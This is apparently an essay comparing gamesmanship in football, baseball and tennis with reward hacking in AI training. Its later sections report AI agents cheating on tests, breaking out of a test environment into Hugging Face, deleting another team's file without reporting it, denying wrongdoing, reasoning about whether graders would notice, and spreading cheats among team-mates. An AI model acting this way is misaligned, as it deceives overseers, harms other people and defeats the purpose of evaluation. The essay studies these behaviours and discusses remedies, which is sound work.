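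Sky Sports also saw more attackers exaggerating contact at set pieces, and UEFA's refereeing director had described exaggeration as a growing problem. The claim that players now prefer contact because of replay is only an allegation, however, and there is a competing explanation. If referees ignore holding unless it clearly affects the attacker, an attacker who really is being held has to show the effect, with or without video.

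To settle this, an observer would have to count the two kinds of fall separately and see whether falls after no contact had declined while falls after minimal contact had increased. David and colleagues put both in one category, so repeating their count of dives would not be enough.

### Goalkeepers who ask for treatment

An outfield player who needs treatment must usually leave the field for a minute after play restarts. A goalkeeper may stay on, since the Laws require each team to have one. He can therefore go down to give his team-mates a rest and their coach a chance to talk to them, without any penalty to the team. The gap here is in the punishment. The referee can see him on the ground but can't tell whether he is hurt, and must assume for safety that he might be.

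FootballTransfers' *One of the most frustrating things about football could be outlawed* (2026) links plans for a new rule to a stoppage that gave Manchester City a break while Leeds were playing well. IFAB's *Circular no. 32* (2026) calls such stoppages a "growing issue", and its trial protocol, *Goalkeeper injury*, attributes the tactic to the exemption. These reports come from the people best placed to hear complaints from every competition, but IFAB gives no figures.

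IFAB's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Goalkeepers were exempt before the tactic became a common complaint, so the exemption alone does not explain why it grew. Displacement is one possibility: teams may have switched to using goalkeepers because the rules kept treated outfield players off the field. Or coaches may just have copied an idea that worked. Displacement should have reduced suspicious injuries among outfield players, whereas copying alone need not have. Derbyshire and colleagues compared minor injuries between teams that wanted a delay and teams that did not, and a researcher could make the same comparison separately for goalkeepers and outfield players.

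English professional football, both men's and women's, is trying a remedy in 2026/27. Liverpool FC's *Premier League adopt goalkeeper tactical timeout rule* explains that when a goalkeeper's injury stops play, the team's manager must choose an outfield player to leave the field for at least a minute after the restart. Under IFAB's protocol, if the coach doesn't choose within ten seconds, the captain must leave. IFAB is also offering competitions a version in which the captain always leaves, except when the captain is the goalkeeper or is about to take a penalty. That version should deter more, because a coach who can choose will pick the player the team will miss least.

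The trial makes exceptions for serious injuries (especially to the head), bleeding, collisions between the goalkeeper and an outfield player, and injuries from a foul that need immediate treatment. These exceptions are hard to object to, but a goalkeeper who wants a free stoppage can still take the obvious course and hold his head. If goalkeepers' stoppages fall overall while those for supposed head injuries rise, that will be a measured case of displacement. Anyone counting would need to start with matches from before the trial and allow for real head injuries.

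### Diving for a yellow card

The VAR can get a penalty cancelled if the attacker dived for it, and the referee can then book him. Elsewhere on the pitch, the VAR normally can't review a dive that wins a free kick or gets an opponent a first yellow card. At the 2026 World Cup, officials got round this limit with the rule on mistaken identity, which was designed for a different problem. The Independent's *VAR will punish more divers at the World Cup* illustrates the original problem with the case of Arsenal's Kieran Gibbs, who was sent off in 2014 for an offence by his team-mate Alex Oxlade-Chamberlain.

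Originally, the VAR could correct such a mistake only between players of the same team. IFAB extended the rule in February 2026, but worded the extension in two ways. Its announcement that month covered cases where the referee "penalises the wrong team". Circular no. 32, a month later, covered cards for an offence that "another player of either team" had committed. A dive fits the first wording fairly well, since the referee has punished the defender's team when he should have punished the diver's. It fits the second badly because there was no foul for another player to have committed, as when the referee booked the American Tim Ream for a foul on Paraguay's Miguel Almirón.

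Bairner (2026) reported in *New FIFA law used for the first time at World Cup* that Almirón was the first player to receive a card under the extended rule, when the referee booked him for simulation in place of Ream. The card made little difference, as Paraguay lost 4–1. The second case, in the quarter-final on 11 July, mattered far more. Five minutes after Switzerland drew level with Argentina, the referee, João Pinheiro, cancelled Leandro Paredes's yellow card and booked Breel Embolo for diving instead. It was Embolo's second yellow card, so he was sent off, and Switzerland lost. "This rule destroyed our game today," said the Swiss coach, Murat Yakin (Robson, 2026, *What to know about new rules and technology*).

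The VAR could act only because Pinheiro had shown Paredes a card. If he had given Switzerland a free kick without a card, or had ignored the fall, Embolo would have stayed on the field. Like the FA's ban on Oumar Niasse, the procedure therefore punished a dive only because it had succeeded. A player who understood this would still have had reason to dive for free kicks, as long as the fall did not look bad enough to get his opponent booked.

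In a circular sent on 27 July, IFAB barred this use of the rule for now. It named no player and admitted no mistake, and the circular applies to competitions that started on or after 1 July, by which time the World Cup was well under way. Press coverage went further. A Reuters report carried by Aletihad took the circular to mean that Embolo should not have been sent off, and World Soccer Talk's *FIFA pushes back on IFAB over Breel Embolo's World Cup sending off* called it an admission of error.

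FIFA replied that the decision had "restored justice" and that IFAB had confirmed its interpretation as valid. It argued that a player should not risk a suspension or a red card because an opponent dived. That is a good reason to cancel Paredes's card, but booking Embolo needs a separate reason. Law 12 provides one by making simulation a yellow-card offence, though this does not settle whether the VAR had the power to raise the matter.

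The rules for 2026/27 treat similar dives differently. Early in 2026, Juventus's Pierre Kalulu received a second yellow card after Inter's Alessandro Bastoni fell under minimal contact. The official in charge of appointing Italy's referees called the decision "clearly wrong", but the VAR was not allowed to intervene. Under the new rules, the VAR may review a red card that results from a clearly incorrect second yellow. A dive against an opponent who has already been booked is therefore less likely to work, while a dive against an opponent without a card is as safe from review as before. The VAR still cannot recommend a second yellow card that the referee missed. Adom Online's *Wider VAR scope and more countdowns for World Cup* explains that allowing this could open every challenge by a booked player to review.

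On 3 October, Prensa Libre's *Más tecnología y menos demoras* (2026) reported that FIFA and IFAB were working on further changes to VAR, offside and timekeeping. IFAB's next annual meeting is due in February or March.

Some people allege that players have moved their dives to where VAR can't review them, but nobody has compared where players dived before and after VAR. The payoffs suggest that most players would gain little by moving. In the earlier worked example, a penalty was worth 0.78 goals and a midfield free kick 0.02, so an attacker who stops diving in the penalty area can't make up the loss in midfield. Getting an opponent booked is worth more than a midfield free kick, so researchers should look first at dives meant to do that.

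### When good conduct carries over

Trestcov found that players from leagues with VAR committed fewer fouls in European matches played without it, which is the opposite of displacement. His result has weaknesses, but it is a measurement, and none of the four football cases includes one. The result also concerns tackles and other ordinary fouls, and players may behave differently when committing other kinds of offence.

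A player decides on a tackle in a fraction of a second, so if he has trained himself to be careful in the league, he may not be able to switch the habit off for a midweek match abroad. But coaches rehearse corners, and everyone involved knows which side is attacking. A goalkeeper also has time to judge whether his team needs a break. Planned offences therefore seem more likely to move, provided that the gap in enforcement is easy to recognise and the gain is still worth having after the move. Impulsive offences seem more likely to decline everywhere or not at all. This would reconcile Trestcov's result with the complaints about corners, but it is a hypothesis fitted to a handful of cases after the fact.

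The corner-kick trial could test it, because competitions must apply to join and some will not. Observers who do not know which competitions have joined could count every hold by either side, punished or not, in recordings from before and after the change. If players move their offences, attackers in the trial competitions should hold less in the seconds before the kick and more at moments the VAR still cannot review, such as before the referee signals for the kick. If restraint carries over, they should hold less at those moments too.

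## Automated judges: line calls, the strike zone and machine-graded answers

Video review gives officials a better view, but a person still has to judge what the pictures show. Camera systems can make some decisions without that judgement, because the only question is where a ball went. Professional tennis began reviewing line calls with such a system in 2006, and Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced one for balls and strikes in 2026. Many AI systems similarly learn from a program that checks their work by a fixed procedure. A catcher can't change a measurement by catching the ball smoothly, so players and models should have less to exploit. How much less depends on how many decisions the machine makes and whether it measures what people care about.

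### What a stolen strike is worth

If the batter lets a pitch outside the strike zone go by, the umpire should call a ball. Pitch framing can lead the umpire to call a strike instead. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

MLB's guide to the statistic, *Catcher Framing*, values each extra strike at 0.125 runs. At that rate, Patrick Bailey, then with the San Francisco Giants, saved his team 25 runs in 2025, or 200 extra strikes. Edgar Quero of the Chicago White Sox, the worst framer, lost his team 13 runs. Analysts usually count ten runs as about one win, so Bailey's framing was worth two or three wins over a 162-game season.

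In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Pitch Framing*, Deshpande and Wyner (2017) used a more detailed method, in which a strike's value depended on how many balls and strikes the batter already had. They estimated that the catcher Miguel Montero's framing saved his team 25.7 runs compared with a baseline catcher.

A catcher who frames a pitch faces no punishment and gives up almost nothing, so framing is worth doing whenever it makes a mistaken strike call more likely. Diving in football is riskier, because the player can be shown a card and may give up a chance to score.

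### Seven years to define a strike

The rulebook describes the strike zone as a three-dimensional box over home plate. It runs from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, as he stands ready to hit. Even with this definition, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside Baseball* that MLB needed seven years of trials to settle on a system for measuring whether a ball touches the box.

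When MLB first tested the strike zone as written in the rulebook, in 2019, players called it uncomfortable. They complained most about curveballs that clip the zone as they drop sharply. Those pitches are strikes under the rule, but umpires usually call them balls. The cameras also had trouble finding the top and bottom of the zone from a batter's stance.

MLB therefore changed the zone. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, a page on the league's statistics site, the new zone is a flat, upright rectangle at the middle of home plate. It is 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5 per cent of the batter's height and its bottom at 27 per cent. For a batter six feet tall, it runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle.

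MLB chose the percentages by trial and error. It tested tops of the zone between 51 and 56 per cent, hoping for fewer strikeouts and more balls hit into play, because fans want action. As the league shrank the zone, walks went up. The final setting slightly reduced strikeouts in testing.

The system precisely applies a zone that MLB chose partly to make games more entertaining. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire-grading website Umpire Scorecards, treats the change as a formal redefinition of a strike. That seems right, since a call the machine can overturn has to follow the machine's zone.

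### Two challenges a team

In some trials, the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) called every pitch and passed the result to the umpire through an earpiece. In a 2024 MLB survey reported by Wang and colleagues, 54 per cent of players and coaches preferred umpires whose calls could be challenged, 38 per cent preferred umpires alone, and only 8 per cent preferred full automation. Fans ranked the three options in the same order. One worry was that full automation would make the skill of framing pitches obsolete.

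MLB chose a challenge system, in which the umpire calls every pitch and the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately contest the call by tapping his cap or helmet. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the call stands. A team that has used up its challenges gets another in each extra inning.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, about 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54 per cent (Associated Press, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, 2026). Catchers won 59 per cent of their challenges, batters 49 per cent and pitchers 40 per cent.

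Players contest only the calls they doubt, so the 54 per cent is much higher than umpires' overall error rate. By Umpire Scorecards' measure, individual umpires called between 91 and 96 per cent of pitches correctly in 2025.

Catchers may win more of their challenges than batters because they see the pitch from behind the plate, or because receiving borderline pitches is their job. They do not seem to win more simply by being choosier, since Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that the fielding side also challenged a larger share of the wrong calls it could have overturned.

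Batters won a higher share of their challenges in the play-offs than in the regular season, according to Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026), published on 12 October. Teams also challenged more often, which would normally lower the success rate. Batters may have learned the zone, or play-off teams may just have batters with better judgement.

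### Why small errors survive

A team that can afford to lose only two challenges has to decide which mistakes are worth contesting. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* gives a rule for this, which treats a lost challenge as costing 0.2 runs. If overturning the call would gain *v* runs and the player has a probability *c* of being right, a challenge pays when

*c* × *v* > (1 − *c*) × 0.2

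The player therefore needs *c* to be greater than 0.2 / (0.2 + *v*).

| Value of overturning the call (*v*), in runs | Confidence needed (*c*) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.125 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 21% |

Getting a ball called a strike is worth 0.125 runs on average, so a batter should challenge the call only if he is at least 62 per cent sure it was wrong. He will rarely be that sure about a pitch that missed the strike zone by half an inch, and those are the pitches a good catcher tries to get called strikes.

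Players do not always follow this logic. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) compares two first-inning calls, each with two outs and both challenges available. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals had runners on first and second and a full count (three balls and two strikes) when the umpire called a third strike. Tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but Marte did not challenge, and the inning ended. A successful challenge would have loaded the bases, a situation worth roughly three-quarters of a run, so he needed to be only about 21 per cent sure the call was wrong. Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with the bases empty. That call was worth only a few hundredths of a run, so he should have been at least 80 per cent sure before challenging.

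Lee and colleagues examined almost 147,000 calls that a team could have contested. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it only about 19 to 30 per cent of the time, and the fielding side 31 to 65 per cent. Having one challenge left instead of two made little difference, except when a call looked very likely to be wrong. Players responded mainly to what they could see, so many wrong calls would probably stand even if challenges were unlimited.

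Framing still gains runs under these conditions. Early in the 2026 season, Sports Illustrated counted 861 pitches outside the zone that umpires had called strikes. Batters had got only 167 of these calls (19 per cent) overturned. If the rest kept their usual value, a stolen strike was worth about 0.10 runs on average, down from 0.125. The real fall was probably somewhat larger, because batters have more reason to contest the calls that hurt them most. Some people quoted in sources that Wang and colleagues cite expect framing to matter more, because a good catcher may also convince the batter that the umpire was right.

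Challenges have also given catchers a second way to gain strikes. Sports Info Solutions' *Bad Pitch Framers Lead in ABS Challenge Success* points to weak framers, such as Tyler Stephenson of the Reds, who can win back some lost strikes by challenging well. Good framers can also be good challengers. Bailey, the best framer of 2025, ranked second among catchers in 2026 with 5.1 runs prevented through challenges. The leader prevented 5.2, so being the best at challenging is worth far less than being the best at framing was.

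Full automation removes the opportunity to win calls by framing, because the call no longer depends on how the catcher receives the ball. The Korea Baseball Organization, South Korea's top league, has used a machine to call every pitch since 2024. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, studied more than a million pitches from the league between 2021 and 2026 and found that the change eliminated the value of framing. Pitchers adapted quickly to the new zone. Lee and colleagues also describe Korean teams using hand signals to tell players where the system had located a pitch.

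### How umpires' own calls changed

The challenge system can affect calls that nobody contests, because the umpire knows any call may be shown on the stadium screen. Lee and colleagues looked for this effect in 4.1 million pitches that batters did not swing at between 2015 and August 2026. They restored the umpire's original decision wherever the machine had overturned it, and compared every season with the 2026 zone. The table gives their error rates for three of the six pitch types they studied, counting only pitches within three inches of an edge.

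| Pitch | Outside the zone but called a strike, 2015–25 | Same, 2026 | Inside the zone but called a ball, 2015–25 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Mistaken strikes fell by 33 to 50 per cent for all six types, while mistaken balls showed no common trend. Better eyesight should have reduced both. Umpires seem instead to have moved the boundary of their strike zone inwards, which made them more likely to call a doubtful pitch a ball. Calls had been switching more abruptly from ball to strike at that boundary for years, and this improvement mostly continued at its earlier pace.

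This change may have little to do with the threat of a challenge. MLB introduced challenges and the smaller zone together, and Lee and colleagues could not separate their effects. Some of the "mistaken" strikes before 2026 were also correct by the standards umpires used at the time.

Some biases shrank more than others. Batters who had often been chosen for the All-Star Game used to get a smaller zone than other batters, and most of that advantage disappeared in 2026. But umpires still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when he had no balls and two strikes. In Korea, where the machine makes every call, Cho and Lee found that the count no longer affected the zone.

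Umpires also reacted to individual reversals. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. After it changed a strike to a ball, the zone shrank similarly, but that shift was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues detected neither shift at the start of the umpire's next game.

Fewer mistaken strikes should mean more walks, as happened when MLB shrank the zone in testing, but players also adjust. Houston's manager, Joe Espada, told the Associated Press that hitters had become more selective, which would add walks, and that pitchers were throwing more aggressively into the zone, which would prevent them. The change in umpires' calls is therefore not enough to work out how many extra walks the system caused.

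Framing has lost value only if the gap between good and bad framers has narrowed. A catcher's framing score compares him with other catchers, so the best can keep their lead even if every catcher gets fewer extra strikes called.

### Fewer mistaken "out" calls in tennis

Tennis gives a clearer test of how review changes officials' behavior, because the lines did not move. The Hawk-Eye system uses several cameras to reconstruct where the ball landed. Players received two or three challenges per set and kept a challenge if it succeeded.

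Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's professional matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both groups, so the researchers could check officials' calls even when nobody had contested them.

Officials became more willing to call close balls in. The rate of mistaken "in" calls on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in fell by 4.1 points.

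The likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If an official wrongly calls a ball in and a player successfully challenges, the point is normally over and the winner is clear. But an "out" call stops the rally. If Hawk-Eye then shows the ball was in, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and one of the players may argue. An official who wants to avoid that dispute has a reason to call a doubtful ball in.

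Officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After the system publicly overturned a call, they shifted their close calls away from that kind of mistake, and the shift was larger after a mistaken "out". But challenges were not random, and public embarrassment or learning could also have contributed.

The comparison between periods is also limited because tournaments chose when to adopt review and the earlier matches came from only seven tournaments. When Almog and colleagues used only events observed both with and without review, the combined shift towards "in" fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

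There was no sign that officials became careless because the machine would catch their mistakes. Almog and colleagues counted the errors on balls landing within 100 millimetres of a line:

| Per 100 close calls | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistakes corrected after a challenge | 0 | 3.4 |
| Mistakes left standing | 13.9 | 9.0 |

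Review corrected just over a quarter of officials' mistakes. Most mistakes stood because players did not challenge them, even though Almog and colleagues report that players very rarely ran out of challenges.

Players do not appear to have exploited the new leniency by aiming closer to the lines. The share of shots landing within 20 millimetres of a line was 0.78 per cent before review and 0.69 per cent afterwards. Few players can aim that precisely, and a lenient official does not help a shot that misses by more than a few centimetres.

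### When a program marks the work

Developers grade AI systems automatically in several ways, and only some of them resemble a camera measuring a ball.

| Grader | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Whether a program gives the right output for chosen inputs | Faults with other inputs, and code that is hard to maintain |
| Answer checker | Whether the final answer matches a known one | A lucky guess or faulty reasoning |
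| Another model acting as a judge | Whether the work looks right to that model | Whatever that model tends to misjudge |

A judging model is more like a human umpire than like Hawk-Eye, because how an answer is presented can influence it. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained against such a judge kept earning more reward after its accuracy had begun to fall.

Tests and answer checkers do measure something, and they can do it without error. The trouble is that developers usually want more than the grader checks. Suppose a library asks a model to shorten its event notices to 50 words or fewer, so that they fit on a screen. The grader counts the words and gives a reward of 1 to any notice within the limit and 0 to the rest. With invented numbers, the model's two habits might compare like this:

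| What the model does | Share of notices within 50 words | Average reward | Useful to visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the date, time and place | 70% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Leaves out whatever is hard to fit | 98% | 0.98 | Often not |

Training would push the model towards leaving things out, even though the grader never miscounts. In the earlier example of a model that invents answers, the evaluator approved inventions 20 percentage points more often than honest admissions. Here the difference is 28 points, so the push towards the worse habit is stronger.

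A more accurate word counter would change nothing. The library could add a check that each notice contains a date, a time and a place. This would remove the advantage of leaving them out, but a notice with the wrong date would still pass.

MLB had the same kind of problem with curveballs. The first automated zone applied the written rule correctly, but that rule did not match what people in baseball meant by a strike. The league found out quickly because players complained, whereas nobody will complain about a word counter unless someone at the library reads the notices.

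### How often models exploit automated tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured rule-breaking in tests of hacking skill and published the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, while staying within set limits. A grader can check the flag exactly, but the flag alone doesn't show how the model got it. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the limits or did something the rules prohibited. None of the models were told to cheat.

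According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran 475 tests on each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. The three OpenAI figures are too close to rank those models with any confidence. When asked afterwards, most of the models did not admit doing anything wrong.

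AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. But AISI counts any breach of the rules in pursuit of the flag as cheating, not only fooling a grader.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

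The widest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others that InternetUA reported from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
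| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of behaviour that count as cheating in this test: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check of free space would have been accurate but would have missed the damage.

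Gemini 3.8 Flash's average of about 63 per cent across the 25 scenarios could mean that it cheated in roughly that share of its runs in every scenario, or that it always cheated in nearly 16 scenarios and never in the others. The second pattern would be easier to predict and guard against. The scenarios are also Gray Swan's own, so the rates do not show how often the same models cheat in everyday work.

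Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent on the same tasks, so automated grading does not lead to one fixed rate. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks, based on its own tests, that cheating depends heavily on how developers trained a model, including any training meant to make it behave well, and not only on how capable the model is. Neither set of tests shows which training techniques made the difference.

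### Errors that measurement removes and errors it leaves

Measuring every decision removes errors in an official's perception, such as those caused by a catcher's glove or the count. A small measurement error remains, which Hawk-Eye reported as 3.6 millimetres on average, about a twentieth of the width of a tennis ball. If that error is random, players cannot exploit it. If decisions are measured only when players ask, mistakes they don't notice or don't think worth contesting also remain, and officials may change which mistakes they make.

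Accurate measurement does not correct a badly chosen target. Korean pitchers who learned the exact edges of the new strike zone were playing well, because the rules of baseball define what a strike is. When a model similarly learns exactly what its grader checks, it is reward hacking and may be doing nothing useful, because its developer wanted working software or a readable notice and used the score only as evidence of that.

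Many decisions also don't depend on anything measurable. Cameras can show whether a defender touched an attacker, and perhaps how hard, but football's rules set no threshold of force above which a fall counts as genuine. IFAB could invent one, as MLB did with its percentages for the strike zone, but attackers would then have a reason to seek contact just above it.

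## Which lessons carry over to training models, and which do not

A footballer and a model in training can both gain from a judge's mistakes, but the footballer faces restraints that the model mostly lacks. Players hear about punishments in advance, bring attitudes and reputations to the match, and face opponents who complain. However, a developer can copy a model, examine it and train it again, which no league can do with a player.

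### Punishments nobody has received yet

A basketball player who heard in 2023 that a flop would give the opponents a free throw could stop flopping before the season began. A training update, however, changes a model only in response to rewards already given, so a penalty has no effect until the model commits the offence and the evaluator catches it.

Rare punishments are less effective in training. In Becker's formula, a large punishment can make up for a small chance of conviction. But suppose a model cheats 5,000 times during training and the evaluator catches an average of one cheat in 10,000. There is about a 61 per cent chance that it catches none, in which case the size of the penalty has no effect on what the model learns.

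A learner without foresight is also bad at inventing tricks, because it can only find them by chance. A player can imagine a fall that would fool the referee and try it in the next match.

Large language models do not fit this picture well, because they can reason about how someone will judge their work. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked its o3 model during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. When OpenAI tested the model's conduct, the share of cases where the model wrote that its conduct might be under test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over this training, although the training included no such tests.

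*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks. In 97 per cent of them, the agent recognised in its reasoning that passing the test conflicted with the instructions, and in 35 per cent it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Because the sample includes only episodes of cheating, it cannot show how often the risk of being caught deterred an agent from cheating.

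Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether such expectations change what a model does. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward coding style A while OpenAI's leadership prefers style B, and the second copy's documents implied the reverse. They then measured

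grader gap = how often the first copy uses style A − how often the second copy does

The gap is positive when a model follows the grader and negative when it follows the leadership. Across successive versions of o3 from a single training run, the gap tended to grow. The last version's honesty also depended far more on what its documents said about graders than an early version's did. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. Whether it broke the promise depended heavily on whether its documents said that graders reward honesty or finished work.

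A model can respond to information about its evaluator, as a player can respond to information about a referee. Early in training, models lack foresight, which probably makes them less likely to deceive their evaluators than players are to dive. This protection weakens as models learn to anticipate their evaluators. The threat of a penalty can then deter them, but only where they expect someone to check.

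### Attitudes that training can rewrite

Players have attitudes to cheating before any referee rewards them for it. *Moral Attitudes Predict Cheating and Gamesmanship Behaviors Among Competitive Tennis Players* linked these attitudes with observed cheating among young players in a competitive game. A few successful dives may weaken a footballer's scruples, but his family, team-mates and life outside football help to maintain them.

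In reinforcement learning, the reward acts directly on the model's dispositions. Kenton and colleagues found that training could override both a harmful instruction and a useful one. When they instructed a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, training it to win the judge's approval brought accuracy back to about its usual peak. When they instructed a critic to confirm correct solutions, rewarding it for defeating the solver taught it to attack almost everything. They regard the first result as a mild test, because an instruction is probably easier to override than a learned disposition.

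Models, however, already have habits from earlier training when they start reinforcement learning. The blog post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that instilling robust values beforehand is a promising protection against reward hacking. A developer can also choose which values to instil, whereas a league has to work with the values its players already have. The large differences between models in Gray Swan's cheating tests are consistent with such choices affecting how models behave.

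On balance, this difference makes deception more likely in models than diving is in football, because the rewards that encourage deception can also remove the restraint on it. Reputation does little to deter deception in models, because evaluators typically keep no record of a model's earlier answers, and public comparisons of cheating rates put pressure on the developer rather than on the model during training.

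### Team-mates instead of opponents

When an attacker fakes a foul, the defender knows there was no contact and has every reason to tell the referee. The person checking the model's answer about open-access journals had no such opponent to point out that the figures were invented.

AI agents increasingly work in teams, but team-mates have less reason than opponents to object to cheating. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents in teams with a member that cheated. When agents were not warned of an audit, Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in 90 per cent of its final reports and Claude Sonnet in 86.7 per cent. The other models mentioned it in 0 to 20 per cent. Telling agents to expect an auditor raised the overall rate only from 29 to 31 per cent, which could be chance.

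AI agents may copy a team-mate's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that once a cheat was accepted, it spread through teams of coding agents that rarely cheated when working alone.

A player who dives has to do it in front of opponents who know what happened and want to expose him. A referee can learn little from a protest alone, because defenders also protest after real fouls. Still, models in training lack such opponents, which makes deception more likely. A developer can remedy this by training a second model to object.

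### A learner the developer can copy and repair

A league cannot replay a season with the same players under a different rule, but AI developers can run a roughly equivalent experiment. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of one model opposite information about its grader. Developers can also read what a model did on each task and fix the tasks that taught it bad behavior.

The developers of a system called Avalon audited their training tasks before starting, but *Avalon-M1* (2026) says the real test came during training, when increasingly capable models were trying to maximise reward. Over the run, the developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of code. Some tasks had leaked their answers, and others were impossible to complete because the problem statement was blank.

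Developers may also be able to find a bad reward before training begins. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it cannot support, and a training schedule that avoids this. Its experiments used small models on programming, school mathematics and an artificial task, so nobody knows yet whether the check works for large models or open-ended questions.

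Inspection also has limits, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, an honest model and one that merely seeks the grader's approval can behave identically while a grader is watching. A missed fault also spreads further than a footballer's bad habit, because every copy of the model has it. Still, developers can repeat training under changed conditions, which makes lasting deception less likely than diving, provided they look for it and are willing to delay a release when they find it.

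### Judging after the outcome is known

The FA had more information than the referee when it later judged Oumar Niasse's fall, but the goal stood. In training, the later, better-informed judgement can determine the reward, so a misleading answer earns nothing if that judgement detects it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised shoppers. Another language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings used in training. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the shopper had to ask about them.

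One version of the chatbot learned from ratings that shoppers gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after a simulation showed them whether the chosen product met the requirement. In principle, the second method works even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the simulated result does not depend on the chatbot's claims. The chatbot then cannot change that result by exaggerating, even if it raises the shopper's hopes.

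Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They scored the real benefit as −1 if someone bought a product that failed the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with lower scores for overpaying.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
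| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to reject the one that misled them.

This remedy suits shopping unusually well, because a product either has 8K resolution or does not. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove good or bad, and errors in a simulation of those years could favour bad advice. Liang and colleagues accept that more complicated situations will need more elaborate simulations. The people in their test also chose from fixed questions and read prepared answers, which is simpler than a real conversation.

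### Letting an opponent object

In debate, one model defends an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both parts in their mathematics experiment. The solver's reward was still the share of the judge's verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If a solution won six of the eight verdicts, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore had an incentive to object, as a defender does when an attacker falls beside him.

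The critic largely prevented the later decline in accuracy. It also raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, which closed about 45 per cent of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers.

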